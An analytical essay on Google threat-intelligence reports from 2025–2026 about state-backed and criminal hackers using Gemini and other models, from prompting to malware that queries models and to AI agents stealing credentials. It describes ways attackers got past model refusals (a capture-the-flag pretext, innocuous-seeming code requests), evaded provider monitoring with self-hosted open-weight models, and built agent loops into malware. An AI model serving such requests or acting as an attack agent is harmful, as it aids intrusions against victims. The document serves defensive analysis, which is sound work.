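# From AI prompts to AI agents in Google's 2026 reports on hackers

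## Google's AI threat reports and where their evidence comes from

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks criminal hackers and state-backed groups, meaning those that analysts link to a government. In January 2025 GTIG published an analysis of how these hackers used generative AI, especially Gemini, Google's family of language models. It has since published a recurring public report on the subject, the AI Threat Tracker, with issues in February, May, September and November 2026. In the February issue, the hackers were mostly typing questions into a chatbot. By November GTIG was describing attacks by AI agents, which are models that receive a goal and a set of tools, then choose and carry out a series of steps, reacting to the results.

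Google is unusually well placed to write about hackers' use of AI because it runs a model that hackers use and owns Mandiant, an incident response business that investigates break-ins for the organizations affected. Its reports are collections of cases, not a survey. A new kind of case may appear because attackers have changed what they do, or because GTIG has found a new way to observe it. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of where the evidence comes from.

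### The stages of an attack

Most break-ins follow roughly the same course. Attackers start with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the target, what software it runs, and which of its machines face the internet. Then they prepare, which may involve writing phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), renting servers, building malware, or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Next they have to get in. According to *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026), the best ways in are still unpatched flaws and exposed credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to an account or service.

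Once inside, attackers set up a way to get back in, look for more valuable machines and move to them. They also maintain a connection to their own server and send instructions through it, which analysts call command and control. Attackers usually end by stealing a copy of the data, and criminals may then demand money for not publishing it.

AI can help at any of these points. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 5, 2025) describes a suspected China-linked attacker that asked Gemini for help with nearly all of them: researching targets, phishing techniques, moving through a victim's network, command and control, and getting data out. The attacker also asked about cloud systems it did not know well.

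The stages take place on different computers, so they leave evidence in different places. Attackers do their research and preparation on their own machines and online accounts, which the victim cannot see. From the break-in onward, they leave traces on the victim's systems. An investigator who arrives after a break-in and a company that reads its own chatbot's logs therefore see different parts of the same attack.

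### What each kind of evidence can show

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of May 11 draws on Mandiant's incident response work, Gemini and GTIG's own research. CyberInsider reports that the September issue draws on similar sources, including Mandiant investigations, tracking of known hackers, and activity that Google's platform defenses detected.

Attackers' Gemini accounts give the best view of their goals and of the early stages of an attack, which no victim sees. Occasionally, the accounts also reveal details that Google can use to disrupt an attack. For example, TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-backed group, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its command server and an encryption key, and Google used both to disrupt the group's campaign.

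The accounts rarely show what happened next. In Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of February 12, GTIG wrote that its understanding of this had improved in late 2025, when it saw links between Gemini prompts and real attacks. The links vary in strength. The connection is nearly direct for UNC6418 (GTIG gives an UNC number to a cluster of activity that it has not yet merged into a named group), which used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other tools to compile information on people in Pakistan and elsewhere. GTIG saw no direct targeting as a result, but it did see similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign soon after. When propagandists asked Gemini for help with articles and images, GTIG did not find the results in circulation.

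Prompts can also be ambiguous. One China-linked attacker got past a refusal by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition for training. Google conceded that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless. So a prompt is often evidence only when analysts already have another reason to suspect the account, and an unidentified hacker may pass for a student.

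The largest gap is what attackers do outside Gemini. APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used malware against Ukraine that sent requests to Qwen, an open model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. The May issue's main case is an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has a fix. GTIG believes the criminals behind it had help from an AI model other than Gemini. Attackers can also run models themselves. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reported that GTIG suspects UNC6508, an alleged China-linked group, of installing open-weight models (models that anyone can download) inside cloud systems it had broken into. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) points out that this evades monitoring by AI providers. No company holds a log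 of such prompts for GTIG to read. Google also disables the accounts it catches, which gives careful attackers a reason to leave Gemini, so its logs probably overstate the share of attackers who are careless or unskilled.

Mandiant's investigators see files, commands and times on the victim's systems, so they can establish what an attacker did and how long it took. They usually cannot see how the attacker prepared, or whether a model wrote a piece of malware before it arrived. They also don't see victims who never notice a break-in or who hire another firm. In its overview of 2025, Mandiant stated that AI mainly gave attackers productivity gains in early stages such as reconnaissance and social engineering, and credited this to GTIG's research. Mandiant's own investigations could hardly have been the main support for this claim, because those stages leave the least evidence on a victim's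 network. Mandiant did add a case of its own, in which a credential-stealing program used an AI tool on the victim's machine.

Attackers' preparation usually stays hidden, but the main case in the September issue is an exception. According to Riley, the attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and then assembled the agents, whose traffic went out from the victim's own addresses. The attacker in effect built the tools inside the victim's systems, which may be why Mandiant could reconstruct the instructions as well as the theft.

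GTIG also studies malware and attackers' servers that turn up outside Gemini accounts and Mandiant's cases, and it follows English- and Russian-language criminal forums. When malware sends requests to a model, its code often contains the request and the model's name. It is harder to tell whether anyone has used the malware on a victim. When GTIG analyzed HONESTCUE, a program that asks Gemini for code, it found that a single user had uploaded the samples to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files against antivirus software. Google concluded from this and other signs that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. If a model only helped write the malware, the code doesn't contain the request, and analysts have to judge from the code's style whether a model was involved.

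Google has a commercial interest in these reports too. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), its notice announcing the November issue, also promotes its security product, Google AI Threat Defense. This is a reason to give the individual cases more weight than the headlines, but not to doubt the cases themselves, many of which contain checkable technical detail. The broadest statements are also the least tied to evidence. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told The Hacker News in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This may well be right, but it is an expert's assumption rather than a count.

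### Three levels of AI use

The word "AI" covers very different things in these reports, and it helps to ask who decides what happens next.

In prompting, a hacker asks a model for help, reads the answer and carries out the next step personally. The questions may be about a target, a translation or a bug in some code. The attack can go only as fast as the hacker acts on the answers, however good they are.

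At the next level, malware or a script calls the model over the internet, usually with an API key (a credential that lets a program use a paid online service), and acts on the reply without waiting for a human. The program's author decides in advance when it calls the model and what it requests. The model might supply a command or a new version of some code, and the rest of the program is ordinary software.

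With an AI agent, the model itself picks the steps. It may scan a system, read the result, try one way in and, if that fails, try another. Attackers usually run agents through an agentic framework, software that connects one or more agents to tools, memory and instructions. Several of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, which uses authorized attacks to find a system's weaknesses.

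In its September issue, quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, GTIG noted that script-based automation "has long been a staple" of hacking, and that AI agents differ because they make decisions as they go. According to Google's May report, the North Korean group APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws. Nothing in the description suggests that the model chose what to do next, so this counts as script-based automation. Other cases are borderline. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, works partly as an agent because it sends Gemini a description of the screen and receives the next tap or swipe in return.

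A human can still be involved when AI acts as an "agent". In February, Google defined agentic AI as systems that can reason, decide and act over many steps "without constant human oversight". The word "constant" allows for a person who sets the target and steps in occasionally. GTIG distinguished agents from full autonomy in September, when it described a theft by agents but added, as Riley reported, that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. The levels also apply to stages of an attack rather than to whole attacks. For example, a group can break in by hand and leave the rest to agents.

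### The starting point in 2025

GTIG's January 2025 report, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, found that hackers were using Gemini to be more productive rather than to gain new capabilities. They prompted it, in the sense defined above, for help with research and fixing code, much as other users do.

Ten months later Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. The evidence, a list of five malware families, was weaker than that phrase suggests. GTIG classed two as experimental: PROMPTLOCK, a proof of concept for ransomware, and PROMPTFLUX, an unfinished program meant to have Gemini rewrite its code. It had seen the other three in real operations. One, FRUITSHELL, contains prompts meant to get it past AI security scanners, but GTIG's description does not mention it querying a model. That leaves PROMPTSTEAL,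 the malware that APT28 used in Ukraine, and QUIETVAULT, the credential stealer in Mandiant's case.

Two families show that malware of this kind existed outside the laboratory, but not that it was common, and GTIG itself called the development "still nascent". Sandra Joyce, the head of Google Threat Intelligence, was more cautious than the report's summary, writing in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. Most of the state-backed activity in GTIG's report was still prompting. The February issue again described productivity gains, and GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed groups or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities". It had noticed growing interest in agents but had seen no evidence of their use in real attacks.

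### The reports from November 2025 to November 2026

Each report covers events from an earlier period, called its observation window, and these windows are loosely defined. The February issue covers the last quarter of 2025, yet GTIG first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025. GTIG presented the May issue as an account of the time since February. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8, takes the May issue as its starting point, while Riley gives its window as the second quarter, which began in April. The September issue's main case dates from that quarter, so it was at least ten weeks old when GTIG published it. SecurityBrief Asia adds that the September research describes an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to full autonomy.

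Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its most striking claim, as reported in Otto's (2026) *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, concerns a system that left noisy forensic traces. Markovic's (2026) *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* specifies that one framework, without human input, exploited flaws for which patches already existed. Seventeen days before this issue of the tracker, GTIG and Mandiant published a joint guide to defending against such frameworks, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). The table omits the guide because it is not an issue of the tracker.

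| Report and publication date | Observation window | Main evidence | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, November 5, 2025 | 2025; the main malware discoveries date from June | Malware samples and Gemini accounts | A "new operational phase": malware that consults a model while it runs |
| Google, February 12, 2026 | Last quarter of 2025 | Gemini accounts, some with links to real campaigns; malware samples | Productivity gains, but no breakthrough capabilities |
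| Google, May 11, 2026 | Since the February report | GTIG's analysis of an exploit; Gemini accounts; Mandiant cases | First zero-day exploit that GTIG believes attackers developed with AI |
| Google, September 8, 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | A Mandiant investigation; Gemini accounts | Agents helped steal thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| Google, November 16, 2026 | Press coverage includes figures for August 2026 | GTIG and Mandiant findings on agentic frameworks | Agentic attacks have crossed "a significant threshold" |

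The two issues differ in their evidence as well as their claims. The February cases come largely from Gemini accounts, and an analyst reading chatbot accounts would expect to find prompting. The main September case comes from inside a victim's cloud, where agents leave traces. Some of the difference between the issues may therefore reflect a change in where GTIG was looking. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because Mandiant was also investigating break-ins in late 2025, and GTIG reported no agents at work in real attacks then.

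## February 2026: state-backed hackers use Gemini as an assistant

In the February 12 issue, Google described how seven groups used Gemini in the last quarter of 2025. Press coverage of these groups can be hard to match up because security companies each have their own names for hackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* gives Mustang Panda as another name for Temp.HEX and Violet Typhoon for APT31. The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* gives Charming Kitten as another name for APT42.

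| Group | Country GTIG links it to | Real attack that GTIG connected to the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6418 | None named | Phishing of the accounts it had researched |
| Temp.HEX | China | A campaign with similar targets in Pakistan |
| APT42 | Iran | None reported |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | None reported |
| APT41 | China (GTIG calls the match "likely") | None reported |
| APT31 | China | None reported, though it asked about specific US targets |
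| UNC795 | China | None reported |

For five of the seven groups, GTIG reported what the hackers asked but no particular attack that followed. There may well have been attacks that GTIG did not see or did not publish. The best evidence concerns UNC6418, which GTIG has not linked to a government, even though the report is mainly about governments.

### UNC6418 and Temp.HEX: from research to targets

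UNC6418 phished all the accounts it had asked Gemini about, in a campaign that Google says focused on Ukraine and the defense sector. This complete overlap makes the link between the chat and the campaign convincing. If the hackers had phished only a few of those accounts, it could have been a coincidence, since anyone interested in Ukraine's defense sector will come across some of the same names.

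GTIG described what the hackers were looking for but not what Gemini answered, so we can't conclude that Gemini supplied the list. Work email addresses are often public, but passwords usually aren't, and hackers who already had working passwords would have had little reason to phish the same accounts. So if Gemini helped, it probably found or sorted addresses, which a person with a search engine could have done more slowly.

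People or ordinary software probably did the rest, which meant choosing the targets, preparing the messages, setting up whatever the messages led to, sending them, and using any passwords that came back. GTIG doesn't mention AI in any of these steps. It also doesn't say how many accounts there were, how many days passed between the prompts and the messages, or whether anyone fell for them. The case shows that hackers used a chatbot to prepare a real attack, but it's unknown whether the attack went any better as a result.

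Temp.HEX researched people in Pakistan and elsewhere, and asked how separatist organizations in various countries are structured and operate. The link to its later campaign is looser, because the campaign's targets in Pakistan were only similar to the people it had researched. A China-based group with an interest in Pakistan might have chosen those targets anyway. Temp.HEX also used other AI tools, so Google saw only part of its research. The hackers still had to check the profiles and decide whom to approach.

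### APT42 and UNC2970: finding a reason to write

APT42, an Iranian state-backed group, prefers to choose its phishing victims rather than message thousands of people at once. According to The Record, it has previously imitated media brands and targeted Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors. People like these won't open a stranger's file without a plausible reason, and APT42 used Gemini to find one.

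Some of its requests were simple searches for organizations' official email addresses and for information on potential business partners. It also had Gemini translate text and explain phrases in languages its members didn't know well. In the most inventive request, the hackers gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get this person to respond. They were using Gemini to help design the deception, but they still had to obtain the biography, judge the suggestion, and contact the target themselves.

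Google warned more generally of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over many messages before the victim receives anything harmful. GTIG describes APT42 preparing for such a conversation, but doesn't report that Gemini conducted one. A few days later, GTIG's chief analyst went a little further in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writing that hackers from North Korea and Iran had moved on to using AI as a "dynamic tool" that can develop social engineering itself and support complex interactions (Hultquist, 2026). The persona request is a good example of AI developing social engineering, but the published cases show little support for complex interactions beyond translation.

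Even translation matters to defenders, though. Clumsy grammar and odd phrasing used to give away many phishing messages, and employees have long known to look for such mistakes. A group that can write fluently in its target's language removes that warning sign without hiring anyone.

UNC2970, a North Korean group, poses as a corporate recruiter to reach people in the defense industry. SC Media's *Google Gemini weaponized in state-sponsored attacks* adds that it overlaps with the Lazarus Group, a well-known North Korean hacking collective. UNC2970 asked Gemini about major cybersecurity and defense companies, specific technical jobs, and their salaries. This information would help someone write a convincing job offer and decide which employees to send it to. The hackers still had to create the fake recruiter and contact the victims themselves.

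A real recruiter would ask the same questions, and a model can't sensibly refuse to discuss engineers' salaries. The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups for Recon* concluded that identifying malicious intent is as much a governance problem as a technical one.

### APT41, APT42 and UNC795: help with code

Hultquist told The Record that it is hard to compare countries' use of Gemini. North Korea and Iran were early to use AI for social engineering, while Chinese groups are developing a variety of uses for agents. The Chinese cases in the February issue lean towards technical work, but the hackers still did most of it by prompting.

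APT41's use of Gemini was perhaps the most ordinary, resembling what many programmers do every day. Several times, hackers who probably belong to this group gave Gemini the README of an open-source tool, the document that introduces it, and asked for an explanation and examples of use. They also used Gemini to summarize knowledge, translate code and solve problems. According to Google, this sped up the development and deployment of malicious tools, but the hackers chose the tools and put them to use.

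APT42 used Gemini for technical work as well as for planning its approaches to victims. While developing new malware, it used the chatbot to debug and generate code and to research exploitation techniques.

UNC795 was the heaviest user. It used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and try to develop technical capabilities for break-ins. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* attributes this routine to a North Korean group, but GTIG places UNC795 in China. According to SC Media, UNC795 was mainly interested in developing web shells, small programs that attackers leave on a web server to control it remotely.

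UNC795 also triggered Gemini's safety systems, and Google wrote that Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create capabilities that break its rules. Yet GTIG described the group as relying heavily on Gemini throughout its attacks. Both can be true if most of the help a hacker needs looks harmless. For example, malware and a payroll program may produce the same error message, and a model that refuses to write the malware may still explain the error.

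### The first signs of interest in agents

Besides asking for help with their work, two of the Chinese groups showed an interest in software that would do some of it for them. GTIG treated this as an early sign of interest in agents.

APT31 addressed Gemini as a cybersecurity expert and used it to automate the analysis of vulnerabilities and produce plans for testing particular targets. In one case the hackers claimed to be security researchers trying out Hexstrike. Hexstrike lets a language model operate security-testing programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. The hackers had Gemini analyze ways to run code on a remote machine, ways around website firewalls, and the results of tests for a common database flaw, all concerning specific targets in the United States.

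Google's account doesn't establish that a Chinese state-backed group ran an AI agent against American organizations. GTIG called the scenario fabricated and suggested that its purpose may have been to generate prompts for penetration testing. The hackers may have mentioned Hexstrike only as part of the cover story, since a researcher testing a known tool sounds respectable. Or APT31 may have run Hexstrike separately and given the results to Gemini, in which case a person was still passing information between the two. The hackers would have been using an agent only if they had connected Hexstrike to a model and let the model choose which tests to run.

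The reference to test results suggests that someone, or some program, had already probed a system, but GTIG reported no break-in. The case shows that APT31 knew of Hexstrike by the end of 2025 and wanted more automation than a chat window offers. In May, Google described a suspected China-linked attacker using Hexstrike against companies in East Asia, although GTIG did not identify that attacker as APT31.

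UNC795 was working on a tool that would use AI to audit a program's source code for flaws. GTIG wrote that this "likely" showed an interest in agents. The caution is appropriate, because such a tool could also be a simple script that sends files to a model one at a time, and GTIG doesn't say whether UNC795 had anything more in mind. It is also unclear whether the tool ever worked, since GTIG wrote in one place that the group used Gemini "to create" it and in another that hackers were "attempting to create" one.

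Apart from the two groups, GTIG had detected a tool called AutoGPT "advertising the alleged generation and maintenance of autonomous agents", but had "not yet seen evidence of these capabilities being used in the wild". GTIG expected more tools and services that claim to contain agents to enter the underground market.

The statement covers only what GTIG had seen. GTIG published no test of the advertised claims, and the word "alleged" leaves open whether the tool did what its sellers promised. AutoGPT is also the name of a well-known open-source project from 2023, and GTIG doesn't say whether it means the same software.

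In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an espionage campaign whose operators had built software around a model so that it could link stages of an attack together autonomously. CyberScoop, which describes that campaign as backed by the Chinese government, pointed out that GTIG had found no state-backed group using Gemini to automate large parts of an attack. Both companies were describing the same period, but someone who read only Google's report would have concluded that attacks by agents were still to come, when one of the clearest examples had already taken place on a competitor's model.

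Google also described APT31's activity more cautiously in the report than it did later. In the report's summary, GTIG wrote that hackers were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic capabilities. Six days later, Hultquist wrote that groups like APT31 were using such capabilities to automate reconnaissance and scale their operations, and counted this among the most concerning developments. The details GTIG published about APT31 better support the summary's wording.

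Hultquist told CyberScoop that the speed and scale of agents may not appeal to some espionage groups if using them makes an operation easier to detect. A group that wants to read a ministry's email for two years gains little from breaking in an hour sooner. Hultquist expected AI to help smaller criminal groups more, on average, than state-backed ones.

### The verdict of no "breakthrough capabilities"

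GTIG had not yet seen state-backed groups with breakthrough capabilities "that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", and Google gave no other definition of a breakthrough. That definition sets a very high bar, because a group could learn to do something entirely new and still leave the threat landscape, the overall picture of who attacks whom and how, much as it was. In the same summary, Google called language models "essential tools" for state-backed groups' technical research, choice of targets and phishing. Both statements can be true, because a tool can become essential to work that people did before they had it, as spreadsheets did for accountants.

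A lower and more informative bar is whether any of the seven groups did something that it could not have done without AI. On the published evidence, none clearly did. Hackers looked up email addresses, invented recruiter personas and debugged malware long before they had chatbots. APT42 may come closest, because Gemini could let a group write in a language that none of its members spoke fluently, but the group could also have found a translator. UNC795 tried to get more from Gemini but met with refusals. APT31's automation might have counted if GTIG had shown that it worked against a real target.

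So the verdict fits the cases, but it is less certain for state-backed hackers in general, because GTIG sees little outside Gemini. The campaign Anthropic reported is the obvious candidate for a breakthrough elsewhere. It largely automated familiar attack steps, though, and whether that counts as a breakthrough depends on how the term is defined.

The verdict also leaves out scale. GTIG wrote of "productivity gains" but gave no figures for the time saved, the number of targets researched, or the success of phishing with and without AI. A large enough gain would matter to defenders even if hackers learned no new techniques. If research is what limits a group, being able to research ten times as many people would let it deceive ten times as many.

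Outside critics mostly objected to the tone. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, said in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) that the report looked like "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. He argued that generative AI can speed up some simple processes, even for state-backed groups, but that it isn't good enough to create sophisticated malware or carry out an entire attack. GTIG had said much the same about these seven groups. A finding of "no breakthroughs" would be an odd way to advertise Google's AI, although it does suit Google, since the hackers were using its product.

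In May Google again reported no breakthrough capabilities, but this time in propaganda campaigns and in attempts to defeat the core security of leading AI models. It did not repeat its February verdict on state-backed hackers in general. GTIG did not say it had changed its mind, so the omission is only weak evidence of a shift, but the February verdict cannot be assumed to be its view in May.

### What Google did about the accounts

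Google disabled the accounts and projects it tied to each of the seven groups. It also used what it learned to improve Gemini and its classifiers, the separate programs that flag suspicious requests, so that they would block similar requests in future. In some cases it also disrupted the hackers' campaigns by using mistakes they had made in protecting their own operations.

Closing an account is worth doing because it interrupts the group's work and forces it to start again, perhaps with a less capable model. But the group keeps the answers it already has. UNC6418 still had its addresses, and APT41 still understood the tools it had asked about. GTIG doesn't say how long any of the accounts had been active. UNC795 worked with Gemini on several days a week, which suggests a period of weeks at least, and it is unclear whether Google was slow to notice or chose to watch for a while. Watching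 can be useful because analysts can keep learning what a group is planning while its account is open.

The hackers can also come back under another name. In May, Google reported that UNC5673, a China-linked group with notable overlaps with Temp.HEX, was using software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, which makes it easy to keep working after losing one account. Another China-linked group, UNC6201, had tried to use a program that automatically signs up for premium AI accounts and is supposed to get past checks meant to block such programs.

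This bears on a second complaint that Kolochenko made to SiliconANGLE. He argued that Google might be liable for the damage because it knew state-backed groups were exploiting its AI, and because better guardrails and stricter checks on customers would have been cheap and could have prevented the abuse. That legal question remains open. Stricter checks would probably stop some careless users, but they would do less against a government that can supply false identities. Guardrails would have had little to catch in UNC2970's questions about salaries.

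### Attempts to copy Gemini, and the COINBAIT phishing kit

The February issue also describes a campaign, unrelated to state-backed hackers, that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's ability to reason. In this method, called distillation, a developer asks one model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is a standard technique and Google sells a service for it, but Google's terms forbid using Gemini in this way without permission.

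Gemini produces intermediate reasoning before it replies, but users normally see only a summary of it. These users' prompts tried to get Gemini to reveal the full reasoning, which would make better training material. GTIG inferred from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across a wide variety of tasks. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

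GTIG attributed such attempts to unnamed companies and researchers around the world, and had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by the state-backed groups it tracks. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) described the people behind the campaign as "commercially motivated". It also called Google's view that the practice is intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded", and remarked that Google's reports on threats to its own products cast the company as both victim and hero. The attempts pose no danger to most Gemini users, but they could eventually matter to victims of hacking because, as GTIG pointed out, someone might copy a coding model to use its abilities without its safeguards.

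COINBAIT is an ordinary criminal tool, a phishing kit (a ready-made fake website) that imitates a major cryptocurrency exchange to collect passwords and the recovery phrases that give access to a wallet. GTIG found it in November 2025 and concluded that its makers had probably built it with Lovable AI, a service that turns written descriptions into working websites. The kit used Lovable's software components and loaded images from its servers. Its code also contained long, tidy status messages recording each step of the theft, which GTIG took as a further sign that a language model had written it. Loading material from a reputable service also helped the criminals, because security filters are less likely to block content from such a service.

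Google linked part of this activity with high confidence to UNC5356, a criminal group that phishes by text message and telephone, though there is some evidence that several groups were using the kit as a service. In one respect, COINBAIT offers firmer evidence than most of the state-backed cases, because investigators could examine what AI had helped to make as well as the requests made to it. It is also a modest use of AI, since criminals were making fake login pages long before 2025 and people still had to lure victims to this one. Nothing in GTIG's description suggests that the finished site queried a model while it ran, as HONESTCUE does.

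## Malware that asks a language model what to do

COINBAIT's makers needed AI only to build it. PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY, three malicious programs Google has described since November 2025, contact Gemini while they run, which puts them between AI prompts and AI agents.

| Program | What it sends to Gemini | What comes back | What it does with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | A request for code that antivirus software won't recognize | New code for the program itself | Saves it, with the aim of replacing its old code |
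| HONESTCUE | A request for a short program that downloads and runs a file | The source code of that program | Compiles and runs it, which brings in the next piece of malware |
| PROMPTSPY | A goal and a description of the phone's screen | The next tap or swipe | Performs it, then sends a description of the new screen |

Only PROMPTSPY tells the model what happened after its last reply. That makes it more like an agent than the other two.

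### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL: code and commands on request

Antivirus software recognizes much malware by comparing files with samples that analysts have already collected, so a program whose code keeps changing is harder to match. PROMPTFLUX's developer wanted Gemini to make those changes. The program, which GTIG found in early June 2025, opens a decoy installer to hide its activity, while a module named "Thinking Robot" periodically asks Gemini for code that evades antivirus software. The module requests only code because the program can't use an explanation.

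PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. According to Google's November 2025 report, the function that would have installed the new code was switched off, although the program did save Gemini's replies in a log file. Another version instructed Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour and to carry over the decoy, the API key and the rewriting instructions, so that each version could produce the next. One faulty reply could end this chain. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX, as it stood, could not compromise a device or a network. Virus writers already had working self-changing malware in the early 1990s, and it needed no internet connection.

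PROMPTSTEAL, which APT28 used in Ukraine, has a simpler design but reached real targets. It poses as an image generator. While the user generates pictures, the program queries the open model Qwen for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents from the user's folders. It runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to the attackers' server. GTIG had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

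The model had little to decide. The requests are fixed, a competent Windows administrator could write the commands, and the model gets no feedback on whether they worked. APT28 probably gained some concealment, because the file doesn't contain the suspicious commands that a scanner would look for. But analysts can search the file for the requests instead.

### HONESTCUE: a harmless request with a harmful use

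Many attackers first install a small program that only fetches a larger one. To do this, HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request for a short program in C#, a common programming language, and uses a legitimate Microsoft component to turn the reply into a program running in the computer's memory. This program then downloads and starts the next piece of malware. Because the generated code is never saved to disk, investigators have less to find afterwards.

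Gemini has no obvious reason to refuse, because the request doesn't mention malware and ordinary installers and updaters also download and run files. Google acknowledged in February that the prompt would be unlikely to look malicious without the context. HONESTCUE's author asked Gemini only for an innocent part and stored the harmful part elsewhere, in some cases on the file servers of the chat service Discord.

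Google's reports give conflicting accounts of what HONESTCUE requests from the model. In February, GTIG wrote that it asks for C# code and, unlike PROMPTFLUX, does not use the model to update itself. In May, GTIG wrote that it asks for ways to disguise VBScript, a Windows scripting language, and uses them to modify itself. The May sentence is presented as a summary of earlier reports, and its wording closely matches the November 2025 description of PROMPTFLUX. GTIG probably applied PROMPTFLUX's description to HONESTCUE by mistake. The February account is safer to follow because it reproduces several of HONESTCUE's requests, all of which are for C#.

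### PROMPTSPY: a loop on an Android phone

The security company ESET (2026) announced PROMPTSPY on February 19, a week after Google's February issue, and credited the discovery to its researcher Lukáš Štefanko. PROMPTSPY's main purpose is to let an attacker watch and control someone's phone remotely. It uses AI for a much smaller task, which is to stop the phone from closing the malicious app.

Many Android phones let users lock an app in the list of recent apps so that neither an accidental swipe nor the system closes it. The steps differ by manufacturer, so a script that always taps the same spot will fail on many phones. PROMPTSPY therefore queries Gemini to find out where to tap to lock itself.

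PROMPTSPY first gets the victim to grant it access to Android's accessibility features, which allow software to read the screen and tap on a user's behalf. Behind a fake loading screen, it opens the list of recent apps and records the text, type and position of everything there. It sends this description to Gemini with the goal of locking the app. Gemini returns an action, such as a long press, and the coordinates. PROMPTSPY performs the action, reads the screen again and sends the new description. According to ESET, it also keeps the earlier requests and responses so that Gemini can follow a task over several steps. The loop ends when Gemini returns a response that the app is locked, and the prompt includes an instruction not to guess.

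This is how an agent works on a small scale. The author fixed the kinds of action available but not their order. If a tap opens the wrong menu, the next description shows that menu and Gemini can choose a different action. PROMPTSTEAL cannot recover from a failed command in this way.

In its own analysis, published in May, GTIG found that the module running the loop is named "GeminiAutomationAgent", and that a separate part of the program supplies the goal and attaches it to the general instructions. GTIG inferred that the developers meant to give Gemini other tasks on the phone as well. ESET had written that nobody can change the model or the prompt. Both accounts may be right, because the program could attach different goals to fixed general instructions. GTIG's inference is reasonable, because general instructions for operating a phone are more than the program needs to press one button.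 Still, locking the app is the only goal that either company has published.

GTIG also reported that PROMPTSPY can replay a victim's PIN or unlock pattern to get back into a locked phone. ESET had already described how the program captures the PIN or pattern, and neither capturing nor replaying it requires a language model.

GTIG presented PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards "autonomous attack orchestration", with malware acting "devoid of human supervision". That describes the loop well enough but not the whole attack, in which the model handles a fiddly preliminary step. Once the app is secured in place, a person can look through the phone by remote control and decide what to take.

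A model is useful for this step because fixed code copes badly with hundreds of different phone screens, though it could have issued PROMPTSTEAL's commands perfectly well. Sorting stolen files also calls for some judgment. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes a Windows program that uses several models to estimate how much money stolen data could bring, then sends the attacker an assessment of each victim. The models help after the theft and play no part in the break-in.

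### Evidence of victims

Neither ESET nor GTIG reported a confirmed victim of PROMPTSPY. ESET had not seen the program in data from devices running its security software, and said it might be only a proof of concept. But ESET also found evidence that suggests it was more than an experiment. Someone had set up a website to distribute the app and a second site, with a login button in Spanish, that probably imitated a bank. The app's name, MorganArg, appears to be short for "Morgan Argentina". ESET also found a related app signed with the same developer certificate, and suspects that this app was meant to lead people to PROMPTSPY.

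The four samples ESET analyzed were uploaded to VirusTotal from Argentina on February 10. The uploader might have been a victim, a bank's security team, or the developers checking whether antivirus software would detect the malware. Both websites were offline by the time ESET looked. Based on clues in the code, ESET concluded with medium confidence that the developers worked in a Chinese-speaking environment, so the upload location probably doesn't show where they were.

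Google said in May that it had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. That doesn't rule out infections, because ESET had explained that the program was never on the store and came from the malware's own website. Google also disabled assets connected with the activity, which shows that someone had been using Google's services to build or run the malware, but not that it infected anyone's phone.

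The evidence that HONESTCUE is not in wide use is stronger. GTIG traced the samples to a single VirusTotal user and noticed many small changes between them, as one would expect from a developer experimenting. One of the requests was for a program that only displays a greeting. GTIG thought the developers had modest technical skill and did not connect them to any group it tracked.

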